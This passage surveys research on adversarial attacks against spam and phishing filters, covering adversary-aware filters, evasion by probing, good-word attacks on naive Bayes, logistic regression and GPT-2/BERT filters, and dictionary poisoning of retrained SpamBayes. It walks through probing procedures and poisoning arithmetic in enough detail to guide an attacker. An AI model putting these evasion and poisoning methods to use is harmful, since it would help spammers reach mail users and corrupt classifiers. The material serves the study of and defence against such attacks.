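Suppose the penalty is 1,000 and the spammer adds "meeting" to the toy message. Its score drops to 4.5, well below 6.22. Suppose also that "meeting" occurs naturally in 1% of spam. The spammer's original message may have already contained "meeting", or the spammer may have added it. Because naive Bayes treats words as independent, the original without "meeting" is 99 times as common as the one with it. When the filter counts both, the probability that a spammer would send this message is 100 times the naive Bayes estimate. That adds ln 100, or about 4.6, to the score, which rises to 9.1,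 and the filter blocks the message.

A pharmacist who really wanted a meeting about free meds would have the same problem. But the new filter also removes some false alarms. A rational spammer would never send the toy message in its original form, since adding one word gets it past naive Bayes. The sum for the original message is therefore zero, and the filter treats it as legitimate. Dalvi and colleagues noticed that legitimate mail that looks like undisguised spam now gets through.

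They did not discuss undisguised spam, which the same formula would also let through. Real spammers do send it, although a perfectly rational one never would. In the study of six SpamAssassin releases, some spammers were still using old methods in 2010. An owner could also run the plain filter and block anything either filter flags, but that would bring back all of the plain filter's false alarms.

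Calculating the sum directly could also be slow, since a message with 20 possible added words has about a million possible originals. Dalvi and colleagues shortened the search by proving that if x′ is the cheapest disguise for some original, it is also the cheapest disguise for any version in which the spammer has already made some of the changes. The filter can therefore undo each change on its own, check whether x′ is the cheapest disguise for the result, and leave any change that fails out of larger combinations. In their experiments, adding up only the single changes worked well, and the filter took less than 5 milliseconds per email.

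### The Ling-Spam experiment

Dalvi and colleagues tested both moves on Ling-Spam, the collection used for the error counts given earlier, which comes from a linguistics mailing list. They divided it into ten parts and tested a filter on each part after training it on the other nine.

The simulated spammer had three methods: adding words at a cost of 1 each, adding words at a cost of 0.1 per character, and swapping words for synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database, at a cost of 1 per swap. A gain of 20 limited the spammer to about 20 words, 200 characters or 20 swaps per message. The table shows how many of the 481 spams got through.

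| Spammer's method | Filter | Misses at penalty 10 | At 100 | At 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No changes | Naive Bayes | 94 | 124 | 165 |
| Adding words, paid by the word | Naive Bayes | 481 | 481 | 481 |
| Adding words, paid by the word | Adversary-aware | 93 | 123 | 164 |
| Adding words, paid by the character | Naive Bayes | 477 | 477 | 477 |
| Adding words, paid by the character | Adversary-aware | 94 | 124 | 165 |
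| Swapping synonyms | Naive Bayes | 408 | 413 | 414 |
| Swapping synonyms | Adversary-aware | 164 | 196 | 229 |

Adding words to spam completely defeated naive Bayes. The adversary-aware filter undid the damage almost exactly, but it performed only slightly better than naive Bayes did without an opponent. This makes sense because a spammer has no reason to change messages that already get through, so those messages contain no added words for the new filter to detect.

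Swapping in synonyms was harder for the spammer than adding words. At the lowest penalty, the spammer could not disguise 73 of the spams well enough, presumably because they had too few words with useful synonyms. But the disguises that worked were also harder for the filter to undo. Swapping added 314 misses to the original 94, and the aware filter recovered 244 of them. Synonyms may be harder to detect because an added word looks out of place in spam, whereas another spammer might have written the synonym anyway.

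The aware filter made no false alarms, except for one when the spammer swapped synonyms and the penalty was 10. That is only one or two fewer than naive Bayes made, but this small difference greatly affects the utilities. At a penalty of 1,000, the average utility per message, calculated from the error counts, is 0.54 for naive Bayes on unaltered mail and 0.89 for the aware filter even when spammers add words. Nearly all of that gap comes from a single legitimate message that naive Bayes blocked and the aware filter didn't, so the large reduction in misses is much stronger evidence for the method than the gap in utility.

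Dalvi and colleagues repeated the experiment on a second collection, which had 789 spams and 642 legitimate messages. With more spam to miss, naive Bayes's average utility against the simulated spammer fell below zero. The aware filter still caught a large share of the spam. When they trained both filters on Ling-Spam and tested them on the second collection, the results were only slightly worse than when they trained on the second collection itself.

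These were favorable conditions for the aware filter, because the simulated spammer behaved exactly as its formula expected.

### What happens after the first round

Spammers and filter owners keep responding to each other, so Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game over repeated rounds on Ling-Spam, with the spammer adding words. At the end of each round, the spammer trained a new naive Bayes model on the latest mail and the filter's labels for it. The spammer then found the best disguise against this model, and the filter's owner calculated a reply.

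The aware filter beat plain naive Bayes in every round, but its utility kept alternating between two values because good words repeatedly stopped working for spammers and then worked again. Suppose spammers add "meeting" in one round. The next model is trained on spam full of "meeting", so the word no longer looks legitimate, and spammers switch to other words. The model after that is trained on spam without "meeting", so it becomes a good word again and spammers go back to it.

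This looks like the rotation in real spam, though the simulation probably exaggerates it because all the simulated spammers switched words at once and each new model trained only on the latest round. A filter that also trained on older mail would presumably lose what it had learned about spammers' use of "meeting" more slowly.

### What each side has to know

The calculations assume that the spammer knows every word weight in the filter, and that the filter's owner knows the spammer's costs and gains. Dalvi and colleagues admitted that this was unlikely in practice, but thought each side could make a rough guess. Lowd and Meek called perfect knowledge unrealistic, since spammers have to learn about a filter by observing it and experimenting.

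A filter's owner can discourage evasion by keeping the spammer unsure which filter is in use. Biggio, Fumera and Roli give an example in *Adversarial Pattern Classification Using Multiple Classifiers and Randomisation*, in which the owner picks one of two filters at random, with equal probability. The spammer gains 5 points if a spam gets through, but loses 3 points by disguising it to beat the weaker filter, or 6 by disguising it to beat both. A spammer who knew the weaker filter was in use would choose the first disguise and come out 2 points ahead. For a spammer who doesn't know, that disguise has only an even chance of working, so it loses 0.5 points on average, and the disguise that beats both filters loses 1. The spammer does best to leave the message undisguised, and both filters block it. The owner can't add too much randomness, because that would mean sometimes using a poor filter.

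The filter owner's uncertainty about the spammer is more of a problem. Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial classification: An adversarial risk analysis approach*, used probability distributions for the spammer's costs and beliefs instead of assuming they were known. Their filter weights each possible original message by the probability that the spammer would have changed it into the one received. They tested it on 4,601 emails, of which 1,813 were spam, against a spammer who could add at most one good word. The filter labeled more than 90% of the messages correctly, and did better on the altered mail than naive Bayes did on the original mail.

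They also tested what happens when the filter's model of the spammer is wrong, by changing the spammer's estimate of the chance of being caught. When the spammer behaved roughly as expected, a filter that treated this estimate as known did about as well as one that allowed for a little uncertainty. Allowing for too much uncertainty made the results worse. When the estimate was far from the expected value, the filter that treated it as known fell behind, while the one that allowed for uncertainty stayed above 87% accuracy. The researchers varied only this estimate, so the test doesn't show how well the filter would work against a spammer who used a different trick.

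The toy message shows how a wrong guess about the spammer's gain can let spam through. Suppose the penalty for a false alarm is 10, and the filter's owner believes the spammer gains 20 from each message that gets through, when the true gain is 2.5. The disguise takes three words and would reduce the gain by 3, so the spammer sends the original message. The aware filter's formula assigns that message zero probability of being spam, because a spammer with 20 to gain would have disguised it. The filter lets it through, although plain naive Bayes would have blocked it.

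### What a change really costs

The owner can also misjudge how much each change weakens the spammer's message. Li and Vorobeychik, in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, criticized the usual practice of measuring this by adding up the differences between the original message and the altered one. If a spammer replaces "money" with "cash", that method counts one word lost and another gained, even though the pitch is as good as before. In their simulated attacks on email from Enron, the collapsed energy company, allowing such substitutions made evasion much easier, and the effect grew with the number of substitutes for each word.

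Dalvi and colleagues had already allowed synonyms at one unit each, but only those in WordNet. A spammer can also use misspellings, such as "claerance" for "clearance", that no list of synonyms contains. The 73 spams that survived their synonym test might have been easier to disguise with misspellings.

Substitution matters most for filters that use few words. Designers usually keep only the most informative words, so that the filter doesn't learn chance patterns in its training mail. Li and Vorobeychik found that the best number of words was higher when someone was trying to evade the filter. They suggested treating interchangeable words as a single feature, so that swapping one for another doesn't change the score.

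The cost of changes matters for newer classifiers too. In *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (2026), Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues calculated the cheapest evasion for four kinds of model that detect phishing websites, using 11,055 sites described by 30 features. They set the cost at 1 for changes an attacker can make within a day and at least 4 for changes that take weeks, such as building up a site's traffic. The attacker could only remove suspicious signs, not add innocent ones.

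The models ranged from logistic regression to combinations of many decision trees. All were very accurate on unaltered sites, and each had a median evasion cost of 2. At least 78% of the changes in the cheapest evasions involved three features that were cheap to alter. Allagan and colleagues conclude that robustness depends on what the features cost to change, not on how complex the model is.

Their supporting theorem nearly restates its premise: if one cheap change would get some share of phishing sites through, then one cheap change is enough for that share. The measurements are more persuasive, though the researchers chose the costs themselves. They also tested ordinary models, none of which was designed to counter the attacker's changes as Dalvi and colleagues' filter was.

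### A spammer who knows about the reply

In Dalvi and colleagues' 2004 game, the spammer never takes the aware filter into account. Kantarcioglu, Xi and Clifton, in *A Game Theoretical Framework for Adversarial Learning*, pointed out that the spammer's strategy responds to naive Bayes. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, objected that each player adapts only once. Both groups looked for an equilibrium instead. Dalvi and colleagues kept the simplification even in the repeated game, where the spammer fits a new naive Bayes model to the filter's labels in each round. They defended it by showing that this model performed about as well as the aware filter.

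Two filters can perform equally well overall and still disagree about particular messages, and a spammer needs only the messages that the aware filter gets wrong. The undisguised toy message is one of them. A spammer who knows that the owner has switched to the aware filter can send "meds", "free" and "click" without adding any good words. Leaving the message unaltered takes less effort than any of the disguises that beat naive Bayes, and it works until the owner notices that spammers have stopped disguising their mail.

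## How much can an attacker learn by testing messages against a filter?

In the 2004 game, the spammer knew every weight in the filter. Lowd and Meek worked out how much a spammer without that knowledge could learn by sending any messages they like and seeing which ones the filter blocks. The spammer starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it accepts, and knows how much each change would weaken the sales pitch.

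Lowd and Meek gave the name adversarial classifier reverse engineering to the spammer's task of finding the lowest-cost message that a filter accepts. They count a type of filter as learnable if some method always finds that message with a number of probes that grows only polynomially with the number of features and the length of the numbers involved. Doubling the number of features might then multiply the number of probes by four or eight, whereas under exponential growth a single extra feature could double it. When the lowest-cost message is too hard to find, they ask instead for one whose cost is at most k times the minimum.

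Some filters would be safe by this standard. If a filter accepts only two messages and the spammer already has the one that serves their purpose less well, a blocked probe gives no hint about what the other one is, so the spammer can only guess. Such a filter would be useless for email, though. Many real spam filters added up weights, as naive Bayes does, and these linear filters are much easier to explore.

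### Measuring the weights

Take the toy message "meds free click", which scores 6.5, and a filter with a threshold of 3.92. The spammer also has an accepted message, "meeting draft notes", which scores −5.0. The spammer turns the blocked message into the accepted one, a word at a time, and sends each version:

| Message | Score (hidden from the spammer) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| meds free click | 6.5 | Blocked |
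| meds free | 5.0 | Blocked |
| meds | 3.0 | Accepted |

The result changed when the spammer removed "free", so "free" must count towards spam. This search takes at most one probe per feature, because the result has to change somewhere between the two messages.

The next step is easier if features can take any value, as the share of odd characters in a subject line roughly can. The spammer then measures the other weights by line search:

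1. Adjust the feature that mattered until the message sits almost exactly on the threshold, halving the range of possible values with each probe.
2. Move that feature one unit further, so that the filter accepts the message with a known margin.
3. Change one other feature in growing steps until the filter blocks the message, then halve the range again to find the exact point. Repeat this for every feature.

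If four units of another feature cancel one unit of the first, the other feature's weight is a quarter as large. Each extra probe halves the uncertainty, so a precise measurement takes few probes.

The cheapest evasion then changes only the feature with the largest weight relative to its cost, because changing any other feature would lower the score less for the same money. Lowd and Meek proved that the spammer can get as close to the minimum cost as desired this way. Their proof assumes that a feature can change by any amount, but the share of odd characters in a real message can't fall below zero, so a real spammer might have to change several features.

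### When a word is either there or not

Line search doesn't work on words, because a spammer can't add a fraction of a word to put a message exactly on the threshold. Lowd and Meek proved that for yes/no features, even learning the sign of every weight is NP-hard. Finding the disguise that changes a message least is a knapsack problem, which is also NP-hard. Their proof uses a filter with whole-number weights, plus one extra word whose weight is less than 1. The extra word can change a result only if some set of the other words adds up to exactly the threshold, and finding such a set is known to be hard.

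But the spammer can evade the filter without knowing every sign. If every changed word counts equally, Lowd and Meek's method always finds an evasion with at most twice the minimum number of changes. It starts from the accepted message and brings it closer to the original spam by undoing one change, or replacing two changes with a single new one, as long as the filter still accepts the result. It repeats this until neither step is possible.

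The method's final message never has more than twice the minimum number of changes. Suppose the method stopped at a message with more than that. A message with the minimum number of changes gets below the threshold with fewer than half as many, so its most helpful change must remove more points than the two least helpful changes in the spammer's message combined. Swapping those two for that one would have kept the spammer's message below the threshold, so the method would not have stopped.

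In the toy example, the spammer starts from "meeting draft notes" and puts back all three words of the pitch, for a score of 1.5. Dropping "meeting" raises the score to 3.5, which the filter still accepts. Dropping either of the other good words as well would raise it to 5.0, which the filter would reject. So the method replaces those two additions with a single change, deleting "meds" from the pitch. The result, "free click", scores 3.5 and differs from the original pitch by one word, but it no longer names the product. The guarantee applies only when all changes are equally undesirable to the attacker, which is not true for a spammer.

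Lowd and Meek tried the method on two filters, naive Bayes and logistic regression (which they call maximum entropy), trained on 500,000 labelled Hotmail messages. The simulated spammer could change any of 23,000 dictionary words. At least half of the evasions it found changed at most 17% more words than necessary, and the worst changed 50% more. But the median number of probes needed to disguise one message was 261,000 against naive Bayes and 119,000 against logistic regression. Restricting the spammer to 1,000 common words cut these medians to 25,000 and 10,000. In 16% of the runs against naive Bayes and 28% of those against logistic regression, the spammer never found a first word that mattered, though starting from a different pair of messages would probably have solved that.

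Later work extended the theory beyond linear filters. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) covers any classifier where either the accepted items or the blocked ones form a convex set, meaning that a straight line between any two members stays inside the set. One example is a detector that accepts anything within a certain distance of normal data. The attacker can find close to the smallest change that evades the classifier without reconstructing the set's boundary. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) also needed fewer probes for linear filters than Lowd and Meek did, but assumed that the filter doesn't change during the attack. Lowd and Meek had left open whether what a spammer learns about a frequently retrained filter would stay useful.

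### Good words, with and without probes

A spammer sending millions of messages would rather have one list of good words that works in all of them. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, also from 2005, Lowd and Meek looked for such lists using the same Hotmail data and the same two kinds of filter. The table shows how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through, using the best list for each method.

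| How the spammer chose the words | Naive Bayes: words | Naive Bayes: probes | Logistic regression: words | Logistic regression: probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent in ordinary English | 898 | 0 | 845 | 0 |
| Frequent in ordinary English, rare in spam | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| First good words found by probing | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
| Best good words found by probing | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

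Random dictionary words are not in the table because spammers were already using so many of them that adding one made a message look slightly more like spam.

Choosing words by comparing public collections of English with a collection of spam worked far better, and required no test messages. Reuters news articles were the best source of words against naive Bayes, where adding 112 words was enough to get spam past the filter, but the worst against logistic regression, where it took 735. A spammer without feedback from the filter would not know which source to use.

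To find good words by probing, the spammer first uses the walk described above to find a message that the filter only just blocks. The spammer then adds dictionary words to it one at a time, and any word that gets the message accepted is a good word. Starting from "Meds free", which scores 5.0, the spammer would find "meeting", "draft" and "notes" but miss a word with a weight of −1.0, because the message would still be blocked. To find the strongest good words, the spammer also adds a spammy word and checks which good words still outweigh it. These comparisons are why the last row has 16 to 20 times as many probes as the one above it.

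Logistic regression missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes when nobody was attacking, but it was easier to beat by probing. Adding its strongest good word achieved 63% of the score change needed to get a typical blocked spam through, compared with 13% for the strongest word in naive Bayes. Lowd and Meek also trained a version of logistic regression with smaller weights. Spammers had to add 60–100% more words to beat it, but it was still more vulnerable than naive Bayes. Both filters were set to block 10% of legitimate mail, a high rate that Lowd and Meek attributed partly to volunteers' labelling mistakes. Filters set to block only 5% were easier to evade.

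Probing is more worthwhile when the filter guards more mail. Lowd and Meek thought 100,000 probes reasonable for getting 10 million messages through, but even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts.

Adding up to 100 words per message from a list of 1,000 cut the amount of spam blocked by 63–87% for naive Bayes and by more than 99% for logistic regression. They then retrained both filters on a separate batch of mail that included spam disguised this way, giving those examples extra weight. The retrained filters blocked about as much disguised spam as the original filters had blocked before the attack.

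Retraining worked well against an old list of words. The spammer didn't probe the retrained filters, so the experiment doesn't measure how quickly a new list would beat them. Lowd and Meek assumed ("and hope!", they added) that filter owners could retrain faster than spammers could find new words.

### One filter that resisted

Other filters responded differently to the same trick. For *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (2004), Wittel and Wu added random words to a short advertisement for anti-spyware software, making 1,000 versions at each length. They sent these to two free filters, SpamBayes and CRM114, without using any feedback.

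CRM114 blocked every version. Its spam scores rose as Wittel and Wu added more common English words, so they suggest that the words may have formed sequences that CRM114 associated with spam. SpamBayes, which can also label a message "unsure", did so for 984 of the 1,000 versions with 50 common words, but it accepted 943 of those with 100 as legitimate. After Wittel and Wu trained SpamBayes on the original advertisement, it still accepted 735 of the versions with 100 words and all of those with 200.

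Words drawn from a whole dictionary also worked against SpamBayes, though the spammer needed several hundred. This conflicts with the Hotmail result. Wittel and Wu thought differences in training mail or scoring might explain such disagreements. They also made all their versions from one message. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) reports critics' objection that this message had almost no header information, which most Bayesian filters rely on heavily.

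Graham-Cumming tested his own filter, POPFile, in 2004. When he added random words without feedback, only 0.04% of the messages got through. He then sent 10,000 versions to a single user, each with a web bug, a remotely hosted image that lets the sender see when someone opens the message. He trained a second Bayesian filter on the results to find which words had helped, and it produced a small set of words that would get a spam message delivered.

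Two of the words were "Berkshire" and "Marriott". Someone in the mailing-list thread *spam classification breaker* guessed that Graham-Cumming had attended a conference in Berkshire and stayed at a Marriott. Both words were signs of legitimate mail for his filter, but not necessarily for other people's.

### Attacks on neural filters

Neural networks can take word order into account, so a list of good words might fool them less easily. In *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, Tang and Li (2025) turned two early language models, GPT-2 and BERT, into spam filters. They found good words by analysing a simpler stand-in filter trained on the same collection of mail, without probing either model. The 11 words for the Enron collection included "kaminski" and "enrononline", and the 23 for Ling-Spam included "linguist" and "workshop". The table shows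 the share of spam that got through.

| Position of the added words | GPT-2, Enron | BERT, Enron | GPT-2, Ling-Spam | BERT, Ling-Spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No words added | 0.9% | 1.2% | 3.3% | 1.9% |
| Start of message | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| After the first sentence | 33% | 35% | 43% | 45% |
| End of message | 5% | 3% | 10% | 4% |

Tang and Li attribute the pattern to the way early words affect how a language model interprets later ones, but a simpler explanation is possible. Their filters read only the first 32 tokens (words or parts of words) of each message. Good words at the start could fill most or all of that space, leaving the filter almost no spam to judge, while words at the end of a long message would not be read. The 100% figures are therefore weak evidence about filters that read whole messages. A real spammer would also rarely have the provider's training mail to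 build a stand-in from.

In *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025) attacked six neural filters that had labelled 97–99% of Enron messages correctly. They used one of the filters to score how spammy each word was, altered the highest-scoring words, and tested the altered messages on all six. Their attacker saw numerical scores, which reveal more than "blocked" or "accepted".

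The most damaging change replaced those words with a token that the filters didn't recognize. Accuracy fell to 55% for the filter that had supplied the scores and also for DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model that the attacker had not queried. For the other four filters, it fell to 76–89%. But these messages had lost their most important words, and Hotoğlu and colleagues concede that it is hard to verify whether an altered email is still spam. When the words were replaced with synonyms, which keep the message readable, accuracy stayed above 93% for all six filters, partly because many of the words had no synonym.

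*Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) cites a study in which swapping and inserting words lowered the confidence of BERT spam filters by up to 30%. A less confident filter may still block the message. Neural filters can be fooled, but these experiments reveal little about how many probes an attacker would need to get readable spam past a modern mail service.

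### Making probes less useful

Graham-Cumming thought it was trivial to defend against probing by giving spammers no feedback. Mail servers should not return delivery failures or error codes, and mail programs should not load remote images. This also harms honest senders, because someone whose message the filter wrongly blocks never finds out and so doesn't try again or phone instead.

Hiding results is also much harder for a large provider, because a spammer can open an account there, as spammers did at Hotmail, and see the same filtering results as any other user. The provider could discard blocked mail instead of putting it in a spam folder, but then honest users could not recover a job offer that was blocked by mistake.

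Rate limits slow probing. If an account could receive only 100 messages a day from unknown senders, the 3,083 probes in the Hotmail experiment would take a month. With 31 accounts they would take a day, so the limit works only if accounts are hard to get. A provider can make them harder to get by asking for a phone number or a payment, but this shuts out some people who can't provide either or who need to stay anonymous. The limit would also delay mail for anyone who suddenly hears from many strangers, for example after advertising a flat.

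Another way to make probing harder is challenge-response, where the recipient's system asks unknown senders to confirm that they are real before it delivers their mail. Coding Horror's *POPFile vs. POPFile* reports that Graham-Cumming deletes these requests, so a recipient who uses the system would never get his message.

Delaying a filter's results by one day would add only about two days to a spammer's search for good words. Lowd and Meek point out that a spammer can test many words at once. The spammer can send all the versions between the blocked and the accepted message in one batch, then test the whole dictionary in a second. The delay would slow line search more, because each probe depends on the previous result. It could also give the filter's owner time to retrain it, but honest users would get sign-in codes after the codes had expired.

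The owner could instead make some results wrong on purpose. If each result independently had a 20% chance of being wrong, a spammer could send each probe nine times and take the majority answer, which would be wrong only about 2% of the time. The filter would also mislabel a fifth of honest users' mail. Lowd and Meek rejected random errors for these reasons. Another option is to pick between filters at random. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) describes an analysis of this approach in which the best policy was usually either to choose with equal probability or not to randomize at all.

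Personal filters limit what a spammer can learn from any one account. Paul Graham, who popularized Bayesian spam filtering, argued in 2002 that the words that best mark a person's mail as legitimate are friends' names and terms they use at work, which spammers can't know. A spammer who needed 10,000 test messages per person would have to send 10 billion to learn these words for a million people. But each user has to label enough mail to train their own filter. Lowd and Meek used shared filters because individual Hotmail volunteers had labelled too few messages. Wittel and Wu noted that organizations find shared filters easier to deploy, even though personal ones work better.

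Personal words are not always secret, either. In *spam classification breaker*, Graham-Cumming (2004) replied to Skip Montanaro's suggestion that he could have taken the words from his own web pages and mailing-list posts, without the 10,000 emails. Programs that harvest email addresses could collect such words at the same time. In 2004 an attacker had to do extra work for each recipient to use this method, but the program in the 2026 phishing experiment did such work automatically.

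## Does retraining on missed spam work, and how can attackers corrupt it?

Lowd and Meek's filters recovered after retraining, but the simulated spammer was still using an old list of good words. Testing whether retraining keeps working for months requires real mail in its original order and a filter that labels each message before it is trained on the correct label.

Cormack and Lynam, in *On-line Supervised Spam Filter Evaluation*, ran such a test on all 49,086 messages that one person received between August 2003 and March 2004. About 82% of them were spam. They tried several versions of SpamAssassin, which combines fixed, hand-written rules with a Bayesian component that can learn. One version received the correct label after every message, two learned from their own labels, and one didn't learn at all.

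| How SpamAssassin learned | Spam missed overall | At the start | At the end | Legitimate mail blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 9.49% | 7.73% | 11.37% | 0.19% |
| From its own labels | 8.11% | 18.03% | 2.67% | 0.11% |
| From labels that its fixed rules supplied | 7.49% | 16.07% | 2.67% | 0.07% |
| From correct labels | 1.51% | 1.68% | 1.36% | 0.07% |

The start and end figures come from a curve that Cormack and Lynam fitted to each filter's errors. The curve fits the two self-trained versions less well because a burst of virus mail early in the test disrupted both.

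By the end, the version that didn't learn was missing about 50% more spam than at the start. The version trained on correct labels held steady, as did five other learning filters in the same test. The self-trained versions were poor at first, but after eight months they missed only about twice as much spam as the version trained on correct labels. Their labels were mostly right because the fixed rules alone caught about 90% of the spam. A trick that got spam past the rules would have given these versions wrong labels to learn from.

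### Why the order matters

If Cormack and Lynam had split the mail at random, the filters would have trained on some of March's spam before being tested on the rest. In *TESSERACT* (2018), Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues measured how much such a split inflates the scores of classifiers that detect malicious Android apps. They used 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware, and scored each classifier by F1. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of malware the classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are right.

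Two published malware classifiers scored 0.91 and 0.83 when apps from all three years appeared in both training and testing. When they were trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the next two years, they scored 0.58 and 0.32. Malware comes in families of close variants, and a random split nearly always puts at least one member of each family in the training set. In real use, new families appear after training. The lower scores also reflect two years without retraining.

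Pendlebury and colleagues set two more requirements for a fair test. The malware and the harmless apps must come from the same period, or the classifier may learn to tell old apps from new ones. The test set must also contain a realistic share of malware. The classifier that scored 0.32 got 0.97 in a shuffled test where 90% of the apps were malware.

### What late labels cost

Cormack and Lynam gave the filter the correct label for each message immediately, which no real reader does. Virus Bulletin's *The TREC 2006 Spam Filter Evaluation Track* (2007) describes a harder test, in which the filter received a message's label only after classifying about 1,000 more. In the mailbox Cormack and Lynam studied, that would be a delay of about five days.

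In *Using old Spam and Ham Samples to Train Email Filters*, Martins da Cruz and Cormack (2009) studied much longer delays. They trained a logistic regression filter on one month of mail and tested it on the latest month in the same mailbox, then repeated the test with progressively older training mail. They measured error as the chance that a random spam message gets a lower spam score than a random legitimate one.

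In one mailbox, the error rose from 0.02% with fresh training mail to between 0.1% and 0.2% with mail six or seven months old. In the other, it rose from about 0.015% to 0.025% over ten months, which is within the margin of error. Martins da Cruz and Cormack concluded that, contrary to a widely held belief, a filter doesn't always need recent training mail.

Old mail may have stayed useful partly because the filter also used the headers, which record how a message travelled. A filter using only the headers did almost as well as one using the whole message, but one using only the body did much worse. Spammers were rewriting their pitches but still sending them through the same networks of infected computers.

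Labels for malware can take far longer. Pendlebury and colleagues cite a finding that antivirus programs need about a year to settle on whether an app is malicious. A classifier's owner must therefore choose between training on threats about a year old and training on some wrong labels. *ADAPT* (2025) proposes replacing the missing labels with the classifier's own guesses, called pseudo-labels, much as SpamAssassin did when it trained itself. *TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of Pendlebury and colleagues' study, found that retrained malware classifiers may still perform unevenly over time, even when labels are available.

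### Retraining on evasions that the owner generates

Waiting for spammers to find the misses is a weak defence, according to Li and Vorobeychik (2018), in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, because evasion is quick and labelling is expensive. They let a program look for the misses instead:

1. Train a filter on the labelled mail.
2. For each spam message in the training set, compute the disguise an attacker would use against this filter.
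3. Add every new disguise to the training set, labelled as spam.
4. Repeat until step 2 finds nothing new.

Nobody has to label the disguises, because the program makes each one from a message already known to be spam.

The toy message "meds free click" scores 6.5, above the threshold of 3.92. Suppose the spammer will add at most two words. In the first round, the program finds that adding "meeting" and "draft" gets the message through, and it adds that version to the training set as spam. If retraining then moves the weights of both words to zero, the only good word left is "notes", which lowers the score to 5.0. The filter now blocks every disguise the spammer is willing to use, so the process ends. A real filter has many more good words and needs more rounds, between 5 and 20 in Li and Vorobeychik's experiments.

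They also proved a guarantee about the filter that comes out at the end. Let "loss" be the total penalty for a filter's errors on a set of messages, where no single penalty is below zero. Then

loss on legitimate mail + loss on disguised spam ≤ loss on the final training set

The left side is how badly the filter does against the attacker that the program simulates. The right side covers the same legitimate mail, the original spam and every disguise from every round. The process stops only when the program finds no new disguise, so the final training set already contains the disguises that the attacker would use against the final filter. Everything on the left is therefore also on the right, and the extra messages on the right can only add to the total. (Both sides also include the same penalty for large weights.)

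A filter that does well on its final training set is guaranteed to do at least as well against the simulated attacker, but it may not do well on that set. If spammers can copy legitimate mail exactly, the training set will contain identical messages with opposite labels, and no filter can get both right. The guarantee also covers only the spam in the training set, not spam that arrives later.

The most important condition is that the simulated attacker covers what real attackers do. Li and Vorobeychik point out that the guarantee no longer applies if real attackers find better disguises than the simulated one does. Finding the best disguise is often NP-hard, so their simulated attacker changes one feature at a time and may get stuck before finding it. Restarting from several random points makes a bad result rare, and Li and Vorobeychik prove a second version of the guarantee that allows for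 the remaining risk. More starting points don't help with kinds of change that the simulated attacker never tries, so one that only adds words will never find "m3ds".

The guarantee also requires the owner to keep all the disguised spam in the training set. Each round adds more spam, and removing some of it or giving it less weight to restore the original balance loses the guarantee. Li and Vorobeychik found that the extra spam did not seem to do much harm to the filter's performance on ordinary mail.

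The researchers also developed a method that calculates the best filter exactly, but it could handle only dozens of features. Retraining did nearly as well and could handle thousands. It also held up well when the test attacker differed from the one in training, although the researchers chose how the two differed.

### Changing the model instead of the data

Even a single round of training on disguised spam can help. When Webb and colleagues (2005) mixed spam with pieces of legitimate messages, the accuracy of four filters fell from up to 98% on normal mail to between 50% and 75%. The filters improved when half of their training messages were these mixtures.

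Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008) report that result in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, where they also tried a different kind of filter. It splits each message into parts, scores them separately, and treats the message as spam if any part is classified as spam. Good words can then lower only the score of the part they are in.

The simplest version cuts the message in half and scores each half separately. The toy message with three good words at the end, "meds free click meeting draft notes", scores 1.5 as a whole and gets through. Its first half, "meds free click", scores 6.5, and its second half, "meeting draft notes", scores −5.0. The first half scores as spam, so the filter blocks the message.

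The spammer can respond by mixing spam words with legitimate ones. "Meds meeting free" scores 3.0 and "draft click notes" scores −1.5, so both halves pass. Jorgensen and colleagues recognized this weakness and offered three other ways of splitting a message that ignore word order. One sorts the words into those typical of spam, those typical of legitimate mail and neutral ones. The other two compare the message with the average spam and the average legitimate message.

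Their filter resisted good words better than ordinary logistic regression, the closest equivalent that gives each message a single score. They found that retraining on attacked mail can also help, so an owner could do both. However, blocking a message because of one bad part will probably block some legitimate mail, such as a colleague's email that quotes an advertisement.

### Poisoning the training mail

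Anyone who retrains a spam filter on incoming mail lets spammers write part of the training set. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) showed how much damage spammers can do this way, even if the filter's owner correctly labels every planted message as spam. The attacks targeted SpamBayes and assumed that an organization retrains it regularly, for example every week, on everyone's mail, and that the attacker can write the body of a message but has little control over its headers.

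Attackers can fill spam with business vocabulary so that the filter blocks legitimate mail. The dictionary attack does this on a much larger scale, putting tens of thousands of ordinary words in each message.

The effect comes from how SpamBayes scores a word. It divides the share of spam that contains the word by the sum of that share and the share of legitimate mail that contains it. Suppose the training set has 5,000 messages of each kind, and "meeting" appears in 50 legitimate messages and 5 spam messages. Its score is 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.01), or 0.09, a strong sign of legitimate mail. After 101 attack messages containing "meeting", the score is 0.68, and the word counts as a sign of spam. The score of a word that appears in a fifth of legitimate mail and a tenth of spam would rise only from 0.33 to 0.37. The attack therefore works mainly on less common words, of which a mailbox contains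 many.

Nelson and colleagues trained SpamBayes on 10,000 messages plus 101 of these attack messages, about 1%. With 90,000 words taken from Usenet discussion groups, the attack made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. The researchers judged that most users would then gain nothing from the filter and might turn it off, which would let all the spam through. The 1% figure is a little misleading because the attack messages are very long. At 2% of the messages, they contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail combined.

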